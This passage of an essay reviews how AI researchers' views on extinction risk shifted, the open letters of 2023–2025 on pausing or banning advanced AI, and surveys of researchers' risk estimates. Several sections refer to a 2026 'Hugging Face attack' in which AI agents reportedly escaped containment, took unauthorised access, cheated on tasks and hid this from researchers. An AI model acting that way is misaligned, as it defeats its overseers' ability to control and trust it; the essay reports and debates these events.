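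In January 2026 Bengio told *Fortune* that this work had made him much more optimistic. Eight months later he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). By then he was also writing about agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* In November he warned that people were racing towards huge dangers (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). These statements are consistent if he has become more confident that somebody could build a safe superintelligence, but not that the leading companies will.

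### Douglas Hofstadter and Scott Aaronson

Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how minds arise from simple parts. In June 2022 he published an essay in *The Economist* about nonsense questions he and a colleague had asked GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it gave a date. Hofstadter concluded that the system had no idea that it had no idea. A year later he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, that AI might soon leave humanity far behind, and that he thought about it almost every day.

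Few experts have reversed themselves as quickly as Douglas Hofstadter, but he changed his mind only about what machines can do. His fear also predated the new systems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, describes in a 2019 book how he told a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified that creativity and humour would turn out to be easy to mechanise, which would make the human mind seem shallow. Someone can have that fear without any view on whether machines will seek power, and Hofstadter has offered no argument that they will. His case is therefore evidence of how surprising the new systems were, but very little evidence about extinction.

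Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas, wrote a blog post in 2008 called "The Singularity Is Far". In 2022 he took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He said he had long thought the problem might matter but hadn't seen how anyone could make progress on it, because a field needs either a mathematical theory or experiments to correct its mistakes. With language models, researchers could finally run the experiments. His reason addressed the old objection, made by Ng and Etzioni, that it was too early to do anything useful, rather than the questions of when superintelligent AI would arrive or whether people could control it.

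Working on safety didn't turn Aaronson into a pessimist. In March 2023 he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at least as high. He doubted that the orthogonality thesis would hold in practice, because he thought an AI that understood human moral philosophy well enough to deceive everybody would be unlikely to care only about paper clips. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against this view, since those agents seem to have understood what researchers would object to and used that understanding to hide it.

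In September 2025 Aaronson reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in a proof, the first time AI had done so for one of his papers. He had clearly raised his estimate of what AI could do. He could consistently keep his low estimate of the probability of extinction, because he had based it on what intelligent systems would want.

### Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus on what language models lack

LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, did not change his mind about the risk of extinction from AI. In 2026 he still called an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" in the Axios article. He has two separate arguments, one about AI's weakness and one about controlling it.

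LeCun's first argument is that language models lack a world model, an internal picture that a system can use to predict what will happen if it acts, as a cat does when judging a jump. Without one, he argues, a system can't plan, because planning means imagining several actions and comparing the results. He has also argued that errors build up. If a model has an independent 1% chance of going wrong at each word and can't recover, a 500-word answer has only a 0.7% chance of being entirely right (0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times), and longer answers are even less likely to be.

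In 2026 AI systems wrote correct proofs far longer than 500 words. The arithmetic is right, so one of the assumptions must be wrong, probably the one that models can't recover from a mistake. Models can notice a mistake and go back, and a proof-checking program can reject a bad step. LeCun could fairly say that generating many attempts and testing them is a kind of planning, which engineers have added to the language model from outside. He could also say that mathematics is unusually well suited to this, because checking a proof is much easier than checking whether a robot has cleaned a kitchen properly. But the Hugging Face agents carried out long, coordinated plans against real computers. LeCun may still be right that world models would work better, but he was too confident about how little people could do without them.

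LeCun's own timeline has changed as well. He had repeatedly said that superintelligence was decades away, but in October 2024 he said that getting his preferred designs to work would take years, "if not a decade". This didn't make him more worried, because his second argument is that AI can be made safe in the way jet engines were. Engineers made jet engines extremely reliable by building them, studying the failures and improving them, without first proving that they were safe. LeCun expects the same of AI, with systems that can pursue a goal only within limits that people have set. The mathematical results of 2026 have no bearing on this argument, which depends on failures being small enough to learn from. Hinton replies that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance".

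Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who taught at New York University, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s because they struggle with cases unlike their training examples. In an early experiment, he used only even binary numbers to train a small network to repeat whatever number it was given. A child would see the rule, but the network failed on odd numbers because every number in its training had ended in 0, so it had never learned to produce a final 1. Marcus thinks reliable AI needs explicit rules and symbols as well as learning. He published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

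In May 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet about 2029 and listed five things AI would still find hard. One was converting ordinary written proofs into a form a computer can check. OpenAI's 2026 proof on the Navier–Stokes problem included a computer-checkable version, so that prediction already looks doubtful. His prediction about working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen looks much safer. Marcus can also point out that a proof checker is the kind of rule-based system he had been recommending.

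In a 2023 essay titled "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", Gary Marcus argued that an unreliable system can still do great damage if millions of people use it or somebody connects it to important equipment. He is sceptical about superintelligence but wants strict regulation, so sorting experts into "worried" and "not worried" misrepresents his position.

### Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on ordinary control

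"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society over decades and that people will stay in charge while it does. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

They separate three steps that are easy to confuse. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organisations change how they work to use them. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes can kill, because hospitals and airlines need evidence, training and legal approval. Hinton's error about radiologists, for example, came from judging how well a program could read a scan, when a radiology department does much more than that. The slow and steady growth in US productivity up to mid-2026 also fits their account.

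Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about control on the difference between ability and power. A brilliant system can be harmless if nobody lets it do anything important. They argue that the paper-clip disaster would require people to give enormous power to a machine that had never shown it could interpret a simple instruction sensibly, and that a company that made that mistake in a small matter would go out of business first. They recommend familiar tools from computer security and engineering, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs. They also want society to become better at absorbing attacks and accidents, since they doubt anyone can keep the technology out of the wrong hands.

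AI's mathematical proofs do little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because a proof is an advance in method. The Hugging Face attack is a more serious problem. Those agents took access that nobody had given them, so their ability became power without an employer deciding to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, probably correctly, that the company's precautions were poor and that better ones exist. But their argument also depends on companies using those precautions under competitive pressure, and a leading developer had failed to.

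In a joint article in late 2025 with people who expect superintelligence soon, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, agreed that alignment is unsolved. They also agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether that will happen.

### Sergiu Klainerman after the proofs

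In September 2026, OpenAI announced that as many as 10,000 agents working together had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down. In October, it released hundreds more AI-written mathematical papers. Later that month, the Princeton mathematician Klainerman (2026) accepted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that many of the results were correct, but argued that they don't show that AI can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without people.

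Klainerman illustrates the first point with two nineteenth-century mathematicians. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions, and his ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI can settle questions as Abel did but hasn't shown that it can change how people think, as Galois did. The Navier–Stokes solution depends on a specially designed external force, which the prize rules allow, and he thinks it teaches little about real fluids. Engineers train AI by giving it a score to improve, and he asks what score could possibly lead a machine to discover calculus or evolution.

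One answer is that natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet produced brains that invented calculus. Klainerman might not accept this, because he holds that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the mind explores that larger reality. If he is right, no list of AI achievements could show that machines think as people do, so his view of the mind is in that sense untestable. His forecast is easier to test, and the result should be clear fairly soon. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that within a few years AI would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman called the prediction irresponsible.

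On self-improvement, Klainerman grants that AI systems have rewritten their own coding software and improved some of the algorithms used to train them, but he notes that people set the goals and the tests. He compares this to the attempts of chemists to make life from scratch, which have produced many of a cell's parts but can't get them to sustain one another. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because half a cell does nothing, while a half-automated laboratory already works faster than an ordinary one, with people filling the gaps as machines take over one task after another.

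El Louadi (2025) made a bolder version of the case a year earlier in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. Part of the evidence is that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to $250 billion while yearly gains on a standard multiple-choice test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But nobody can score above 100% on that test, so gains had to shrink as models got near the top. El Louadi also wrote that nobody had observed autonomous strategic awareness in an AI system, a claim that the Hugging Face attack weakened eight months later. The claim that no AI has sustained its own improvement without people has held up better.

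If Klainerman is wrong about what AI can do, he has no argument that people could control it. He treats the fear of losing control as a product of the ambition to build superintelligence, and advises companies to build useful tools instead. The computer scientist Cal Newport is in a similar position. He argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligence. He blames the Hugging Face attack on recklessness, which he compares to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway and hoping that one gets through. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and wants the government to intervene.

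### Comparing the reasons

| Person | Earlier view | Later view | What the stated reason concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Human-level AI after 2070, and hard to control (2015) | 5 to 20 years (2023); "significant chance" of extinction (2026) | Arrival |
| Bengio | Knew the arguments but set them aside | Alarmed (2023), then hopeful about a safe design (2026) | Arrival, then control |
| Hofstadter | Language models are hollow (2022) | They may soon eclipse people (2023) | Arrival |
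| Aaronson | Far off, and nothing useful to do yet | Worth working on (2022); about 2% (2023) | Whether research can help |
| LeCun | Decades away and controllable | Perhaps a decade (2024), still controllable | Arrival, with no added worry |
| Marcus | Neural networks are unreliable | The same, so regulate them | Weakness |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow to spread and controllable (2025) | No clear change | Adoption and control |
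| Klainerman | AI lacks creativity | The same, after the proofs (2026) | Weakness |

The people who became alarmed did so mainly because AI was arriving sooner than they had expected. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were new evidence of that, and what AI did in 2026 has mostly supported their view. In 2023 there was far less new evidence about whether people could control AI, and Hinton's argument on that question was essentially the one Bostrom made in 2014. The agents' behaviour in 2026 was more relevant to it. Hinton and Bengio took that behaviour as a warning about the machines, but Newport thought the warning was about the companies.

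Social influence surely played some part. Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent findings. But LeCun has known both of them for decades and wasn't persuaded, and Hinton's respect for less worried colleagues lowered his public estimate of the risk.

The press makes conversions look more common than they are, because a "godfather" who regrets his life's work is a better story than a professor who hasn't changed his mind. One way to avoid this bias is to look at a group chosen for some other reason. Of the three people who shared the 2018 Turing Award, two became alarmed and one didn't. Three people are too few to represent the whole field, but they give a more balanced picture than the headlines did.

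Newspapers also simplified the motives. Metz reported that Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Hinton said in an interview for the University of Edinburgh a year later that he had left because he was old, and used the occasion to warn about the existential threat because so many people were calling it science fiction. The two accounts are similar, since he had also told Metz that he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. Researchers who still work for an AI company may be holding back for the same reason, and a list of people who publicly changed their minds would miss them.

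## 2023 to 2025: open letters on pausing AI and preventing extinction

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked for more research on AI safety, which both sceptics and pessimists could sign. In a March 2023 letter, it asked AI companies to stop part of their work. Over the next two and a half years, various groups published five more appeals, and several groups of experts published replies.

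### The call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter's signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The signers also wanted lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm that AI causes.

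Bengio, Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, and Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March. By August 2026 the institute's count was 31,810. The institute invited anyone to sign, so the count is not limited to experts. At first, people could add somebody else's name. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the early fake signatures included those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began to verify new signatures.

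It was also unclear which systems the pause would cover. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, made this complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the limit as models "larger than GPT-4", whereas the letter's limit was based on performance. A model half the size of GPT-4 that performed better would break the letter's rule but not the FAQ's. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so its rivals couldn't have applied the FAQ's rule either.

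### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The institute cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", as evidence that AI poses "profound risks". The paper's four listed authors, including Mitchell, objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds distracts people from harm that companies already do, such as exploiting workers, taking artists' work, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. They also thought such talk misplaces the blame, since someone who holds a "mind" responsible for what a program does may forget the company that built it. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

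Gebru and colleagues were right that the pause letter left out exploited workers and stolen data, but they overstated their criticism when they wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter mentioned propaganda and job losses, and it proposed watermarks for synthetic media, a measure they also supported.

Their claim about distraction is plausible, because officials have limited time, but they gave no evidence for it. Some remedies would also address both present and future harms. A law that makes developers liable for what their systems do would cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice as well as an agent that breaks into computers. By the time of the Hugging Face attack in 2026, AI systems were already causing harm by adopting methods nobody had asked for. Gebru and colleagues' point that the builders are responsible also applies to that attack.

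### What signers of the pause letter believed

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports why early signers of the pause letter signed it. For a course project at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of these signers had much hope of a pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about.

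Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signer hadn't read all of it. All three signed anyway because they wanted companies, governments or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since an executive who wanted to delay a product could now point to outside pressure.

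Many of them worried most about false information, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies, concerns close to those of Gebru and colleagues. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build the technology.

The interviews show that a signature is weaker evidence of someone's views than it seems, because it doesn't prove that the signer agrees with the text, let alone shares the organiser's fears. They can't show what share of all signers feared extinction, since only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, and those with mixed feelings may have been keener to explain themselves.

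### The extinction statement and the British reply

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew (2023) counted more than 350 signers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Norvig, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and groups of economists, philosophers and climate scientists. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. LeCun did not sign, and neither did any leader of Meta, where he worked.

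The statement contains no proposal. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion". A researcher who fears ridicule may keep quiet about extinction, but has less reason to once Hinton and hundreds of others have signed. If the statement worked this way, some of the alarm that followed came from people who were already worried and now felt able to say so.

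The lack of a proposal also made it easy for executives to sign, because they didn't have to change anything. The charge of hype that Gebru and colleagues had made in March applies here too, since a company that calls its product potentially deadly is also advertising its power. That may explain some of the executives' signatures, but not the signature of Hinton, who had just left Google.

BCS, the professional body formerly called the British Computer Society, began collecting signatures for an opposing letter on 7 June. BCS (2023) recorded 1,374 signatures by 14 July, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi's. The signatories declared that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and that it would be a force for good if people made the critical decisions about it correctly. They didn't explain what would happen if people made those decisions badly, which was what worried the other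 side.

BCS's better argument against the pause was that some countries and organisations would ignore it, which would give the least scrupulous an advantage. This is a serious objection to the March letter, whose signers wanted a pause that everyone could verify but didn't say how they could do so. But it is no reason to think that AI is safe, because if AI is dangerous, being unable to pause its development makes the danger worse.

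BCS wanted regulation, professional licences and international standards, but it wanted governments to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. That could work well for a program that reads X-rays, because the risk depends on how the hospital uses it, but it would work badly for a system that escapes from its developer before anyone has bought it.

### A detailed plan, and the case for openness

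In October 2023, 25 experts published their own plan, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Besides Bengio and Hinton, they included Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had won the Nobel prize in economics, and Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar. The journal *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

Their argument is partly economic. Suppose two insurers use AI to settle claims, and only one pays staff to check its decisions. The other can charge less, so the careful firm has to stop checking or lose customers. If companies, governments and armies all face this pressure, people could gradually give up control even if no AI system seeks it.

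Bengio and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They did not calculate how much safety research would be enough, so the one-third figure is better read as a call for a large increase than as a precise target.

They also wanted the burden of proof to fall on developers. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, since a model that fails a test may later succeed with better tools. Developers would therefore have to make a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low, as aircraft makers already do. Under the proposal, governments would also be ready to require licences for the most capable systems or halt their development.

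The most useful idea in the plan is probably that strict rules should take effect automatically when AI reaches a given ability. For example, a law might require much tighter security once a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who expects it in 2090 could both support that law, because it would cost developers very little until then. This avoids much of the dispute between Etzioni and Russell about whether it was too early to act. But the rules depend on tests to detect the ability, and Bengio and colleagues had just explained why tests can miss it. They propose large safety margins, so that the rules apply early. Sceptics would then have to accept the costs sooner, which would revive some of the old disagreement.

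Bengio and colleagues wrote that dealing with present or future harms was "not a question of either/or", because both often have similar causes and remedies.

A few days later LeCun and about 70 others, by DistilINFO's count, signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a letter timed for the British government's AI Safety Summit. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight company control was the only protection from large-scale harm.

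Openness helps outsiders find faults. But a company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, and it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The extra scrutiny is probably worth that risk when a model's worst fault is bad legal advice. If a model could help somebody start a pandemic, though, the harm from a single misused copy might outweigh the benefit of all the faults that volunteers found. Bengio and colleagues proposed a compromise in which outside auditors would examine a powerful model's inner workings without the developer releasing it to everyone. They also wanted regulators to leave small, predictable models and low-risk academic research alone, which would preserve much of what the Mozilla signers valued.

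### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed risks ranging from inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, and wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and a company that rushes its safety tests, for example, may not be breaking the law.

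The employees asked companies for four commitments:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding financial benefits that employees had earned.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. They would let employees raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

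A company could reasonably object to the last one, since an employee might misjudge a risk or reveal something that helps criminals. The employees partly accepted this, agreeing that people should first use an internal channel, once an adequate one existed, and avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily.

Five of the 13 signers still worked for one of the companies, and only one of those five, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter. The anonymous signatures support the suspicion that lists of publicly worried experts leave out worried employees of the companies, but 13 signers are too few to estimate how many. Company employees issued another statement in 2026.

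OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee was not a response to the employees' letter. VentureBeat reports that the company had announced it a week earlier, after several of its leading safety researchers left. Bengio and colleagues had asked regulators to require whistleblower protection the year before the letter, so any later law could be credited only partly to the employees.

### The call for red lines

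At the United Nations on 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced a call for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley that Russell founded. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed at the launch. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, later listed over 300 people and 90 organisations.

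The signers include the Nobel-winning economists Joseph Stiglitz, Daron Acemoglu and Oliver Hart, and Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister. Their signatures don't show that they feared extinction, because the text never uses the word and its list of dangers includes mass unemployment, disinformation and human rights violations, any of which could have persuaded an economist to sign. Marcus, who doubts that superintelligence is near, also signed. Economists issued their own statement in July 2026.

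The organisers didn't commit signers to any particular red line, but gave examples. One would forbid leaving the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI, a limit the United States and China had already agreed on. Another would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through hacking. The Hugging Face attack shows how hard that line would be to apply, because lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had "released" the agents and whether a platform for sharing AI models is critical infrastructure. Governments can agree that a line should exist more easily than they can agree on where it lies or who checks compliance. By early December 2026, in the last month before the deadline, they had not reached the agreement the signers wanted.

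Three days after the launch, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, spoke at a meeting to open a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Baerbock 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). The call could hardly have caused that meeting, because a new UN process takes longer than three days to set up. The call was more directly connected to a panel on red lines at a separate UN-week conference, described in Communications of the ACM, because the campaign had arranged to present the call there.

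### The statement against building superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement shorter than its 2023 letter. Signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that people could build it safely and control it, and the public clearly supported it. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signers at the launch, and by August 2026 the institute had counted more than 134,000. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists an unusually mixed group of signers, including Hinton, Bengio, Acemoglu, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

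The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults and published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current, unregulated development of advanced AI. Tegmark, the institute's president, exaggerated these results when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Etzioni had exaggerated the results of his 2016 poll in much the same way. The 64% figure, already a clear majority, is a better guide to what people thought about superintelligence.

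Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) signed the statement, and his *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* describes the argument that followed. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that any workable version of the prohibition would be much less pleasant to sign, because stopping everyone from building superintelligence would require a global authority with enormous power, which might itself be dangerous. He also didn't see how research could continue if developers had to prove a system safe before building it.

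Tegmark replied that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. Tegmark's comparison shows that people can reasonably state a goal before they have a plan, but it doesn't show that a good plan exists.

A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the amount of computation used to train AI:

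| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |

Anyone with more than 16 of the leading AI chips of the time, together worth about $500,000, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, since those could make the limits on computation useless.

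This plan supports part of Ball's objection. Mowshowitz had argued that a reasonable prohibition would barely affect AI development for years if, as many critics believed, superintelligence was still far away. But nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues set their limit low, at about a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public. They admitted that their agreement would give up useful AI, create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and lack political support at present. They thought these drawbacks worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of extinction, but someone who put that chance at 0.1% could reject the plan.

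### What the letters changed

Companies did not pause after the March 2023 letter. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that they have since built systems substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4. Reiner believed the letter had slowed companies a little, but he also said it was impossible to know.

Governments acted after the letters. President Biden signed an executive order on AI and Britain hosted its summit in the same week of autumn 2023, according to Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023). Both countries set up AI safety institutes around that time. The letters were not the only cause, because officials had also seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 and would have had to respond to them anyway. Public concern also had causes besides the letters. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement, it could already cite a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened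 humanity's future.

The letters more plausibly influenced what governments talked about. ChatGPT gave ministers reasons to discuss cheating, fraud and jobs, but the British summit concentrated on the safety of the most advanced models. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) records a discussion with the government a few weeks before the summit, in which participants worried that a focus on speculative long-term risks would make the public think nobody was dealing with present ones. After the summit, four British national academies called for action on both kinds of risk in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. A mention of existential risk in a statement from such bodies would have been surprising two years earlier.

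The letters' influence is hard to separate from that of the people who signed them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes an American policymaker who said the country couldn't afford to ignore the worries of "Hinton or others" about the end of humanity. Hinton had signed the extinction statement, but the policymaker may have been thinking of his many interviews.

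Other effects are easier to trace because people cited the letters. BCS collected its signatures to counter the spring warnings, and Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to show how the prohibition called for in October 2025 could work in practice.

The press attention didn't last. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalled the warnings of 2023 and concluded that "we moved on". It also described the pause letter's 30,000 signers as experts, though most of them had never claimed to be.

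The pause letter may also have somewhat harmed its own cause. Mowshowitz declined to sign it but was glad at first that it existed. By 2025 he thought he had been wrong to be glad, because the letter had weakened the extinction statement and let opponents mock anyone worried about advanced AI as someone who had wanted to stop it in 2023. This is one person's judgement, and the heads of three leading AI companies still signed the extinction statement only two months after the pause letter. But BCS used the weaknesses of the pause proposal in its campaign against the idea of an existential threat, although whether a pause is a good idea and whether the threat is real are separate questions.

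## 2022 to 2026: what surveys of AI researchers and forecasters found

From 2022, survey organisers asked thousands of AI researchers, as well as professional forecasters and security officials, how likely they thought extinction was and when they expected dangerous machines to arrive. Open letters don't show what each signer thinks about these questions. The survey answers seem to contradict one another. About half of the researchers in one survey gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance, but only 3% in another named it as their biggest worry.

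### The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023

The research project AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. In 2022, Grace and colleagues invited people who had published at either of two leading conferences in the previous year, and 738 (17%) took part. In 2023 they added three conferences and a journal, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Researchers from the added venues gave much the same answers as the others, so the wider sample probably explains little of the difference between the two years' results.

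Grace and colleagues gave different wordings of the same question to randomly chosen groups, which let them measure how much the wording mattered. Everyone who reached the question about long-run effects had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 nearly all of them also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

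| What respondents gave a probability for (2023) | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

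People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than people asked about extinction from AI in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain part of the gap, but naming a particular cause probably also made the disaster easier to imagine.

The average answer to the first question was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the second. People answering the first question were told to assume that the machines exist, which should, if anything, have made their answers higher. But they also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, while people answering the second question considered extinction on its own.

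### How a median of 5% and a mean of 16% arise together

Suppose ten researchers answer the second question like this:

0%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 50%, 70%

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which is 5%. The ten answers add up to 160, so the mean is 16%. The two most worried researchers contribute 120 of those 160 points. If both had said 20%, the mean would have been 8% and the median still 5%.

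The median better reflects what an ordinary researcher thinks, but reporting it alone leaves out the researchers who think disaster is more likely than not. The mean is more useful to someone who has no idea which of the ten to trust, because picking one at random and believing them gives a 16% chance of catastrophe. Reporting only the mean, however, makes the typical researcher sound three times as worried as they are.

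Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. This is some evidence that the high answers weren't careless, though people may also think more about the subject because they are already worried. Respondents' seniority made little difference to their answers.

Many respondents who leaned towards optimism or pessimism also saw some chance of the opposite extreme. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

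### Arrival dates moved, but the median risk did not

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that they can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
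| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave a preliminary figure of 37 years away, down from 45 in 2016, but the time between the surveys accounts for six years of that drop. The final analysis put the date at 2060. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

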